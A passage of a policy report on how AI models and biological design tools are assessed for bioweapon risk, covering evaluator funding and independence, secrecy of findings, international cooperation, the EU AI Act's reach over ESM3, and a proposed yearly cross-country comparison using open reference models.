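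Partial lists can also reveal the names. If the assessors named all 57 tools and identified the 29 that needed no action, anyone could work out the other 28. Even a count of red tools by category might identify one if the category contained only one or two well-known programs.

Roehner and colleagues would keep the thresholds at each gate secret as well, so that nobody can evade them. This secrecy conflicts with a standing practice's need to publish its methods. An independent reviewer could resolve much of the conflict by examining the thresholds in private, checking that the assessors set them in advance and applied them consistently, and publishing the conclusion. Manlangit and colleagues made a similar compromise by publishing their code but withholding the files that linked particular tools to risks.

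Complete secrecy would also do harm, because a developer who never learns that a tool is rated red cannot improve its safeguards or reconsider the next release. Assessors should therefore tell the developer privately, as security researchers often do when they find a software flaw. Those researchers can usually publish the details once users have a fix. There may never be a fix for a biological tool that people have already downloaded, so assessors would have to keep the names of red tools private for much longer. They could still publish their general method, the overall totals and how often direct tests had proved them wrong.

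## Who pays, and whether evaluators stay independent

Monitoring more than a thousand biological tools, testing some of them and repeating laboratory trials would cost money every year, even when nothing alarming happens. Evaluators currently rely on government budgets, donations, fees from the developers whose models they test, and free use of those models. A payer can influence an evaluator's work without dictating its conclusions, by choosing the subject, holding back the report, withdrawing access or declining to renew funding.

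### Government budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates frontier models, according to Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026). Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government's 2025 settlement gave it £240 million. British spending reviews set multi-year budgets, so the institute can hire and plan tests well beyond the next model release. Its work includes biological red-teaming. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax.

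The American institute, CAISI, has far less. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a budget of $1.85 billion, according to a letter from members of the House (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), so CAISI gets about half of one per cent of that. It could receive less than $10 million, because the wording quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* is "up to $10,000,000".

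CAISI may soon get more money. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, while the budget for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount in committee, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

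Congress had settled none of this when fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. Six weeks later, a spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still marked as a draft. An institute cannot easily promise a virologist a lasting job if it learns its budget after the year has started.

Public funding means an evaluator doesn't have to depend on developers' fees, but it gives the government influence over the evaluator. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, reportedly in part because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The centre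 kept testing models, so taxpayers were funding assessments they could not read. A larger budget would not have prevented any of this, but a law could fix the director's term and require the centre to publish its assessments.

Evaluators' career plans may also affect their independence. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that such experts could easily earn more in industry and that he wants to recruit them for "tours of duty" in government. This is a practical way to get good people, but a scientist on a two-year tour may have to assess a model from a company she hopes to join afterwards.

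People also move between AI companies and government in Britain. AISI employs former OpenAI and Google staff, and Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs, used to be the prime minister's adviser on AI. These moves bring in knowledge that evaluators need, and they do not show that anyone has softened a result. Making testers wait before joining a company they had assessed would reduce the temptation to soften results, but it would also discourage some recruits.

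The European Union hires contractors for some of its expertise. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, and one of the six lots covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Under a contract like this, the Commission decides what the contractor looks for. A contractor that wants the next contract has a reason to please the Commission, but not the developers.

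### Fees and donations

SecureBio asks developers to cover its costs for some assessments and takes no money for others. This funding lasts only as long as the engagement, and SecureBio's statement of principles does not list the amounts. SecureBio refuses any payment that depends on the results and does not give developers financial control over its work.

These rules address the crudest conflict of interest, in which a developer pays more for a more favorable report, but they cannot stop an evaluator from hoping to be hired again. How much that hope matters depends on how much the evaluator needs the developer's business.

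Suppose an evaluator earns and spends £3 million a year, has £1.5 million in reserve, and gets 40% of its income from one developer. If the developer leaves after a damning report, the evaluator loses £1.2 million a year, which its reserve can cover for 15 months. If the developer had supplied only 10% of its income, the reserve would have covered the loss for five years. Readers would therefore learn more from an evaluator that disclosed its largest payer's share of income and the size of its reserve than from one that disclosed only that it had received a fee.

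Evaluators that take no money from a developer can still fear losing access to its next model, so a ban on fees would not make them fully independent.

When a non-profit carries out assessments without charging a fee, donors usually have to cover the cost. Donors have the advantage of having no product to protect. But they choose which subjects to support, and a donor who gives because they believe AI is dangerous may prefer evaluators who agree with them. Grants also often end after a few years, so philanthropy is better suited to trying out new methods than to paying for the same measurements every year for a decade.

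### The British package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced about £600 million of spending on AI, much of it described as protection against biological and other threats. Only part of this will pay for testing models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an extra £120 million for AISI, £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and £65 million for tracking disease and developing countermeasures to priority pathogens. Reid's report gives these sums in euros, apparently by mistake, since its dollar conversion is consistent with pounds.

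Of these three sums, only the £120 million for AISI goes to a body whose job is to test AI models. AISI also studies hacking and other dangers, and the Treasury does not say how much of the money is for biology. It also does not say how long the money has to last, although it specifies three years for a £23 million grant to the AI Economics Institute. The £120 million would add £40 million a year to AISI's budget if spread over three years, or £20 million a year if spread over six.

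The AI Biosecurity Lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government's description of the lab in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. This should please people who would put other biosecurity measures ahead of model assessment, but for now it adds no money for assessing models.

OpenAI will give the lab £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. With the government's £100 million, the lab's starting resources could total £300 million, with up to two thirds coming from the two developers.

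That fraction depends on how the companies price their own services. A £1 credit costs the company only the computing behind it, and the lab can't use it to pay a biologist or buy a freezer. The government still supplies the cash that the lab can spend as it likes. It also intends to raise philanthropic money, but has not announced an amount.

The credits will still shape the lab's work. Scientists who can use Claude and OpenAI's models for free will tend to build their detection software around them, and may find it expensive to switch when the credits run out. The companies also decide who gets access to their most capable models. The government says the lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee drawn partly from industry. It has not yet said who will sit on the committee, or whether the two donors will be allowed to.

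This dependence is tolerable for vaccine research, because a vaccine's trial results don't depend on who supplied the software. It would be a serious problem if the lab started assessing AI models. The lab's remit includes biological risks that advances in AI make possible, so a minister might one day ask it to assess Claude, but AISI should keep that job.

Even then, the government would have something to lose, because it would be relying on OpenAI and Anthropic to support a prominent new laboratory while AISI tested their models. To limit the pressure, the government could publish its agreements with both companies and insist on a fixed term during which neither could withdraw credits because of AISI's findings.

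### What one yearly cycle might cost

Evaluators publish much less about their costs than about their methods. There seem to be no public cost figures for building a biology benchmark, doing a pre-release assessment, or running a laboratory trial like Active Site's. AISI's Challenge Fund for AI security research offers a rough yardstick. The fund totals £5 million and offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

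Such a grant would not cover a trial like Active Site's. Its 153 participants were each due to attend 39 four-hour sessions, nearly 24,000 hours in total. At an assumed £15 an hour, paying them would cost about £360,000, excluding laboratory rent and reagents.

The table shows the estimated cost of one year's assessment. The amounts of work are based on published tests where possible, but the prices are assumptions: £150,000 a year for each staff member (including overheads), £80 an hour for outside experts and £15 an hour for participants.

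| Work in one year | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New benchmark | 300 questions, each taking ten expert hours to write and check and two and a half to try out on other experts | £0.3 million |
| Quick tests of new models | 30 models at £20,000 each | £0.6 million |
| Close assessments by experts | Ten models, each taking six people four weeks, plus computing | £1.0 million |
| Study of novices at a computer | 200 people for 40 hours each, plus two staff and some graders | £0.5 million |
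| Laboratory trials | Two of Active Site's size, each with ten staff for six months, plus premises and materials | £3.0 million |
| Monitoring of biological tools from documents | Eight staff | £1.2 million |
| Direct tests of biological tools | 28 tools, each taking two specialists four weeks | £0.7 million |
| Management, security and publication | A quarter of the total above | £1.8 million |
| **Total** | | **£9.1 million** |

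If the prices were all too high or all too low by up to a factor of two, the total would be between £5 million and £18 million. Larger laboratory trials could raise the total just as much, since running two trials with 250 people in each group would alone bring it to about £18 million. Each group would need roughly that many people to give a good chance of detecting that AI had doubled the success rate. Trials with trained biologists would cost more per person.

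The cycle's cost of £9.1 million is about $12 million at late October's exchange rate. That is more than CAISI's whole 2026 budget, which also has to cover hacking and other work besides biology, but less than half of the $28 million requested for 2027. Transformer puts the funding of Britain's AISI at almost six times CAISI's, or a little under $60 million a year, so AISI could start now and pay for the cycle with about a fifth of its budget. CAISI would need new money or would have to drop the laboratory trials.

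### A pooled fund or a levy

There is a fair case for charging the industry for the tests, provided that companies cannot use their payments to choose or punish their evaluators. Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. A thousandth of that would pay for the entire cycle. Developers also create the need for the tests and benefit when the public believes the results. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the British technology trade body techUK welcomes the new money for AISI, which it had requested, and praises the institute's credibility.

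In a pooled fund, several payers contribute money and someone else decides how to spend it. AISI already leads one, the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the project started in July 2025 with over £15 million. The first backers included British and Canadian public bodies, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

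Pooling contributions gives each funder less influence. If one of ten equal backers leaves in anger, the fund loses a tenth of its income. The Alignment Project is an encouraging but limited precedent, because its grants pay for research rather than evaluations of its backers' products. A company that is happy to support research might stop contributing to a fund whose report had delayed its latest launch, and its competitors might follow.

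A levy would legally oblige developers to pay for assessments. Legislators could set the total for five years and divide it among companies by their revenue from general-purpose models. If three companies earned £6 billion, £3 billion and £1 billion from these models, they would contribute £5.4 million, £2.7 million and £0.9 million towards a £9 million cycle. A board with no members from the companies would then appoint the evaluators and assign them to models. Developers would owe the same amount whatever the evaluators reported. There is a precedent in Britain, where the financial regulator charges the firms it supervises.

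Charging a fee for each new model would be simpler but would work less well. A company could avoid the fee by calling its next model an update, and the evaluator's income would fall in a year with few new models, even though it still had laboratory trials to run.

Opponents can reply that companies would still find ways to influence an institution they pay for, such as lobbying to shrink the levy or complaining that evaluators were wasting their money. A five-year funding settlement makes this harder but does not prevent it, and lobbying would be fiercest in the fifth year. Ordinary taxation has the same weakness, as CAISI's position shows, and the evaluator would face a new budget fight every year.

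It is also hard to design a levy that reaches everyone who creates the risk. A charge on sales would cover a foreign company that sells its model in Britain, but not one that gives away an open-weight model and earns nothing from it. Most university groups that build biological tools could not pay at all. Frontier developers would then be paying to monitor other people's software, and they could reasonably object, although their agents may make those tools easier to use, which partly answers the objection. A cleaner solution would be for taxpayers to fund the work on biological tools and for the levy to cover the rest. In the estimate above, the work on biological tools comes to about £2.4 million, including its share of management.

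A permanent fund might also give evaluators a reason to exaggerate risks. If their jobs depend on legislators staying worried, they may prefer tests that produce worrying results. This applies whoever pays, and deserves as much attention as developers' temptation to understate risks. The board could have a second team repeat some of the tests, and decide whether to reappoint an evaluator by how well its results held up, not by how many dangers it reported.

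Secure funding would ease the shortage of skilled staff over several years, because it would let evaluators offer longer contracts and train biologists who have never tested an AI model. In the short term, though, two new institutions with generous budgets might just hire people away from SecureBio and AISI.

A levy would also need to come with a legal right of access. Without one, a developer could pay its share and still refuse to supply the version of its model that has no safeguards.

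## Whether countries can share one practice

A levy and a right of access would apply only in the country that passed them, but an epidemic could spread to other countries. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), and developers in 76 countries have built biological tools. No country can test all these models and tools alone, so officials need to know how far they can rely on results from other countries.

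Countries could share a practice without sharing an institution. Their evaluators would have to test and report similarly enough for a reader to learn something about the models by comparing a result from Shanghai with one from London.

### Evaluators from four jurisdictions

In August 2026, NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, launched the AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice. "AIxBio" means the overlap between AI and biology. The group's participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that develop or run biological tests of AI, and SecureBio provides technical advice. According to NTI, many of these evaluators have been developing their methods in parallel, with little technical contact.

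The group is part of the AIxBio Global Forum, through which NTI brings together scientists, policymakers and others. More than forty people signed the Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, including scientists at Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and research bodies in India and Nigeria. They warned that within the next few years AI might help someone design a pathogen worse than any in nature. The statement shows that experts in these countries see the same problem, but they signed as individuals, so it does not show what their governments would agree to do about it. It also does not propose common tests.

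The working group's first line of work is comparability, meaning what two tests must have in common for their results to be compared. NTI's example is the reasoning-effort setting. Suppose laboratories in London and Shanghai each give the same model two hundred descriptions of blank PCR gels. London sets the effort to "max" and the model diagnoses 160. Shanghai sets it to "high" and the model diagnoses 140. Both counts are correct, but if neither laboratory reports the setting, readers may suspect that one of them made a mistake or is hiding something.

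A year later, Shanghai tests the model's successor, again on "high", and it diagnoses 150. The new model looks worse than the old one when compared with London's 160, but better when compared with Shanghai's own 140.

Reporting the setting would clear up this confusion, but NTI points out that even full reporting cannot show that two tests measure the same ability. If London used written descriptions and Shanghai used photographs, a model might do well on one test and badly on the other. In such cases, the group plans to state that the results are not comparable and to identify the study that would show whether the tests measure the same ability.

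Another line of work connects tests to threat models. The group will look for terms that evaluators use differently, and will distinguish AI help for novices from AI help for people who are already capable. Without that distinction, one country might use "high risk" to mean that a system helps a student, while another uses it to mean that a system helps a state laboratory.

The group will also evaluate published tests, checking whether scores hold steady across repeated runs and different graders, whether models have seen the questions in training, and whether benchmark results match those of uplift studies. Finally, a test result alone seldom justifies withholding a model, so the group will specify what further evidence each kind of result needs to support a decision.

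The first products should be a research agenda, a classification of tests, a reporting template and an exercise in interpretation. The template could do for red-teaming and uplift studies what STREAM does for benchmarks. In the exercise, every participant will receive the same finding, real or invented, and say what they would do about it. The organisers will then work out whether any disagreement comes from how people read the evidence, their threat models or their thresholds for action. Diplomats would find this useful, because more research could settle a dispute about evidence but not one about how much risk to accept.

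The group's participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and they may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards or biological protocols. The group will not test or certify models, audit companies or decide on releases, and its recommendations will be voluntary. NTI does not publish the membership list, and participants may not reveal who said what. This probably makes it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to speak frankly. But outsiders can't tell whether the main government institutes take part, and a template is much more likely to be adopted if they do.

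### A network of governments without China

Governments do similar work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they founded in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members, which do not include China. The network's first guide, completed in July 2026, also covers comparability, including model settings and scoring rules, but for AI tests in general rather than biology specifically.

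Members can test models together, as the British and American institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. But access comes from agreements between a company and a national institute. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes the latest of these, under which Microsoft, Google and xAI give models to the American and British institutes before release. Microsoft also plans to share its testing priorities and methods with the network's members. That would help the Kenyan institute design a test, but would not give it an unreleased model to test.

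In September 2026, Axios reported that the Chinese and US governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. Such talks could give government laboratories on both sides permission to take part in common tests, which NTI's group cannot do. American voters would probably not object. In a YouGov poll that NTI commissioned with ReThink Media, 85% of registered voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks. However, NTI favours such cooperation, and people often agree with a general proposal more readily than with its details. A bilateral dialogue also depends on relations between the two governments and leaves out other countries.

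### Two scientific reviews

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an established yearly review. World leaders asked for it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. More than thirty countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the second edition. Bengio and colleagues list China among them but not the United States, although many researchers at American universities worked on the report. The writers had full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations.

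The report covers general-purpose AI and summarises existing research, so it cannot fill gaps where no research exists. But it could publish a yearly comparison produced by others. Its writing group already includes Richard Moulange, who worked on the Global Risk Index, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. Its weakness is that it depends on one government and one institute, since AISI runs the secretariat with Mila, a research centre in Quebec.

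The United Nations' newer Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty scientists from 37 countries. They serve in a personal capacity, and their first full report is due in 2027, according to Shorouk News' *فريق الأمم المتحدة العلمي المستقل يطلق أول تقييم عالمي لفرص الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). They also plan periodic assessments and briefs on particular subjects. Their preliminary report of July 2026 went to all 193 member states, likely a wider readership than any institute's test results will have.

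Biology is a small part of the panel's work. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas, from economics to child safety, and biological threats are one kind of misuse among several. The panel's co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that it required broad scientific agreement before including a finding. This makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it would delay warnings about a new and disputed danger. The panel acknowledges the general problem that evidence may become clear only when it is too late to act.

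In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026), Bradley McNeil questions whether the panel can be as neutral as its "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" suggests, arguing that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is already political. For example, a country that cannot afford imported vaccines may accept more risk from an open protein-design tool than a country that makes its own vaccines. An international review should therefore publish test results separately from any policy recommendations, so that countries can accept the results and still disagree about the policy.

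### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no formal system for checking compliance, and negotiations to add a legally binding one collapsed in 2001. In 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and asked it to recommend, among other things, a permanent way to review new science. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the chair opened the August session by pointing to viruses designed with AI.

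Under the draft plan, all members could join a large review group, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would do the detailed work. UNIDIR (2026), a UN research institute, describes a similar board for the chemical weapons treaty, with 25 members who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. According to CBW Events, negotiators have already agreed that members' compulsory contributions would pay for the committee's experts. That would give the committee steadier funding than most evaluators have.

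The committee's usefulness for AI would depend on how often it reports. Some delegations wanted annual reports, while others wanted reports only for the treaty's review conferences, held every five years. A five-yearly assessment would describe AI models that nobody still used. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) records progress in August towards annual reports, with a compilation for each review conference.

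A second issue is whether the experts must agree. At an earlier session, some delegations asked for consensus reports, although CBW Events notes that many of them would accept a report that set out differing views. Speakers at UNIDIR's event in August thought that recording dissent could be more useful than hiding it. Recording dissent would be essential for AI and biology because experts disagree about how much a benchmark score means. A unanimity rule would also let one of the 25 block an unwelcome finding.

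The plan may still fail. After 55 working days of talks, members had agreed, at least informally, on about 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the group decides by consensus, and agreement on a paragraph binds no member until all of them accept the whole document. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference warned that the process "risks imploding" without agreement.

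Diplomats can lag far behind scientists, as a dispute in August showed. The United States proposed deleting a sentence that mentioned the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a code of conduct for researchers, while China would accept no verb weaker than "acknowledge". Yet the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Tianjin University's biosafety centre had both endorsed INHR's call for regular evaluation of AI systems.

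Even if the negotiation succeeds, it would produce an advisory committee with no right to test anything. The committee could still use other people's assessments and bring the findings to governments that have no evaluators of their own. RAND's Risk Index Observatory, for example, was among the tools presented to delegates at a UNIDIR side event in August.

### What European law can require

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these arrangements that can compel a company to cooperate. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce dangers, including help with biological weapons. The Commission could therefore obtain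 evidence that AISI and CAISI can only request. However, its powers cover only models on the European market, and confidentiality rules limit what it can share.

Experts disagree about whether the Act covers biological tools. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined one prominent tool, ESM3, in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, while the two larger versions run behind the developer's safety filters.

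The duty to assess biological risk applies to ESM3 only if the model passes two legal tests. The first is whether it counts as a general-purpose model. The Act requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but does not say whether many tasks within biology are enough. One of its recitals suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training qualify, which favours including ESM3. In its guidelines, however, the Commission looks for a model that used more than 10²³ operations in training and can generate language, whereas ESM3 generates proteins.

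If ESM3 did count as general-purpose, it would still have to pose systemic risk. It falls well short of the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities. The annex that lists the criteria for designation gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. Qureshi and colleagues infer that legislators had biology in mind, and that the guidelines exclude biological models before the Commission considers their risk.

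Their legal argument is persuasive, but one of their numbers looks wrong. They give 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations for the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens (small units of data). A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ for a model of that size. The published figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If the figure is for the largest version, the smallest, which anyone can download, probably fails the guidelines' computing test as well as their language test.

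The evidence of danger is also weak. Qureshi and colleagues judged from documentation that ESM3 might ease four of seven steps towards an attack, and they call this judgement subjective. The Commission would need stronger evidence to defend a designation in court.

They suggest four remedies:

- designate ESM3 under the Commission's existing powers, by reading "generality" broadly;
- rewrite the guidelines, which are not binding and which the Commission can change alone;
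- amend the Act so that a model can pose systemic risk without being general-purpose;
- use other laws, such as export controls or the proposed European Biotech Act.

They prefer a designation combined with new guidelines because it would be quick. An amendment would take years, but it would cover tools that are not general, which the quick route leaves out. A tool that did one dangerous task extremely well would not be general under any reasonable definition, and it might be more worrying than ESM3.

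### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Task | Access to unreleased models | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI and Concordia AI's group | Compare methods and reporting | None | Evaluators beyond China, the EU, Britain and the US |
| Network of government institutes | Develop common methods | Through members' own agreements with companies | China and most other countries |
| International AI Safety Report | Review research on general-purpose AI | None | Countries that nominated no adviser |
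| UN scientific panel | Review AI as a whole | None | No UN member, though the experts come from 37 countries |
| Science committee of the weapons treaty (proposed) | Advise treaty members | None | States outside the treaty, and companies |
| EU AI Act | Regulate models on the European market | The Commission can demand it | Countries outside the EU, and probably most biological tools |
| US–China dialogue | Official talks on AI | Whatever the two governments arrange | Everyone else |

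The bodies with the widest membership have no access to models, while those with access represent few countries. This is probably because a company that hands over an unreleased model wants to know who will see it, and a government that fears leaks prefers a small group of allies.

Each institute in the network relies on its own government for funding, so wealthy members can do far more than others. Compulsory contributions would give the treaty's committee a broader funding base, but they would pay for experts to meet and write, not for laboratories.

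Countries with no frontier developer are in the weakest position. The UN panel found that many governments lack the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems independently. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) adds that developing countries often depend on technology they cannot build, inspect or audit. These countries would suffer from an epidemic as much as any other, and perhaps more if their hospitals were weaker.

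Experts from these countries are often missing from the discussion too. RAND and NTI held a workshop at the 2025 Paris AI summit on how AI safety institutes should handle biology. The participants came from advanced industrial economies, according to *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025). In the treaty negotiations, Niger proposed that the choice of experts should reflect fair geographical representation, and many delegations agreed. Only the United States refused to join a consensus on the wording.

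### Will states share findings about weapons?

Governments have good reasons to keep biological findings secret. A detailed result might help someone cause harm, reveal what an intelligence agency knows, or expose a weakness in a national company's product. Sceptics conclude that an international practice would produce only vague statements.

The working group's rules concede much of this. They exclude almost everything a state would want to hide, but still allow participants to discuss:

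- the settings and tools a model used;
- how evaluators scored the answers and how often they repeated the test;
- whom the test compared the model with;
- what kind of attacker the evaluators had in mind;
- what the result does not show.

None of this would help anyone make a pathogen, but it is most of what a reader needs to compare two results. The objection therefore applies much more to the contents of a dangerous test than to comparing scores.

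The group's members discuss only what is already public, so it is weaker evidence that states will publish new scores. A score can embarrass a government or its leading company even if it contains no dangerous detail. OpenAI's system cards and SecureBio's dashboard provide some precedent for publishing scores anyway.

The hardest case is an urgent finding. Suppose a British evaluator discovers that a Chinese open-weight model gives unusually good help with a dangerous task. A public warning would advertise the model to people who want that help, but silence would leave other countries unprepared. The evaluator could use a private channel to tell the developer and other governments' institutes what kind of help the model gives, without sharing the prompts. This would provide what participants in the Paris workshop asked for, a way to share information while protecting its source. The channel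 would have to exist before anyone needed it and, in this example, include China.

Sealed computing could protect both sides' files when an evaluator tests a foreign company's private model. But the processor's manufacturer is harder for rival countries to trust than for two companies in one country, because it may be subject to one of the governments.

Politics may be a greater obstacle to a shared practice than the need to keep weapons information secret. In June 2026, the American administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, including the harmless parts. An institute that cannot publish anything cannot take part in a yearly comparison, even if its partners carefully protect dangerous details.

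### The least that would work

Many political leaders and scientists want something much stronger than a voluntary comparison. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026) reports that in October about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems capable of hacking. An international oversight body could do more than any arrangement in the table. But the weapons treaty's members have spent almost four years negotiating an advisory committee with no power to inspect, so a body with that power is unlikely to be created soon.

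A yearly comparison could start without signing a treaty, accessing unreleased models or exchanging secrets. It would need at least one evaluator in each of the four jurisdictions, and would work as follows.

1. The evaluators choose five open-weight models of differing strength as references. Everyone downloads identical files and keeps them.
2. Each year, a small team writes a new set of questions about harmless laboratory work, such as copying genes from yeast, and publishes it on the day testing begins.
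3. Each evaluator runs the questions several times, with web search turned off, on the five reference models and on whatever newer models it can use.
4. Everyone fills in the same form, which records the model version, reasoning effort, tools, scoring, refusals and the spread of results.
5. All the results appear on the same day, with any disagreements about what they mean.

If evaluators publish the questions immediately, nobody has to trust a foreign laboratory to keep them secret. A model also cannot have trained on questions written after its developer finished it. Harmless questions should lead to few refusals, so evaluators would have less need for versions without safeguards.

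The reference models make the results comparable. Suppose one of them scores 62% in London and 57% in Shanghai on the same questions, and the gap remains after repeated runs. Both laboratories have the same model file, so the difference must come from how they ran it. They might trace three points to a poor Chinese translation and never explain the other two. If London then reports 80% for an American model and Shanghai, with the translation corrected, reports 71% for a Chinese one, the two unexplained points cannot account for the nine-point gap. A gap of only two points would not show that either model was stronger. The unexplained difference might be larger for stronger models, so the references should vary in strength.

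The same files also let evaluators compare scores from one year to the next. If a reference model scores 60% on the 2027 questions and 52% on the 2028 questions, the new questions are harder, because the model has not changed. A new model that scores 80% in 2028 has therefore improved on a predecessor that scored 80% in 2027. Evaluators would add stronger reference models from time to time and run the old and new ones together for a year.

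A test about yeast does not measure how much a model knows about viruses. Institutes with secret tests could rank the five reference models on them and publish only whether the order matched the order on the harmless questions. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so an exact match would be unlikely by chance. A match would suggest that the harmless test captures some of the same ability, and publishing it would reveal almost nothing about the secret test. It would not prove that the two tests also agree for a model with unusual biological training.

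The cost would be small. The yearly budget assumes £20,000 for a quick test, so five evaluators each testing five reference models would spend £500,000 in total. The questions would cost about £300,000 more. Tests of newer models would add to this, but many evaluators already run them.

Existing bodies could do most of the remaining work. NTI's group could supply the form, and the network could train evaluators. The International AI Safety Report or the UN panel could publish the comparison. The treaty's committee, if members create it, could include the findings in an annual report to governments. The Commission could use its powers to check closed models that a voluntary comparison would miss.

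A country with no frontier developer could take part fully in the reference tests, because its evaluators would need only computers, some trained staff and files that anyone can download. A laboratory in Nigeria that got the same scores as those in London and Shanghai would have good evidence that it could assess the next open-weight model itself. The open files also make it harder for any one government to stop the comparison. If the American administration again barred CAISI from publishing, SecureBio or a university could run the same models on the same questions.
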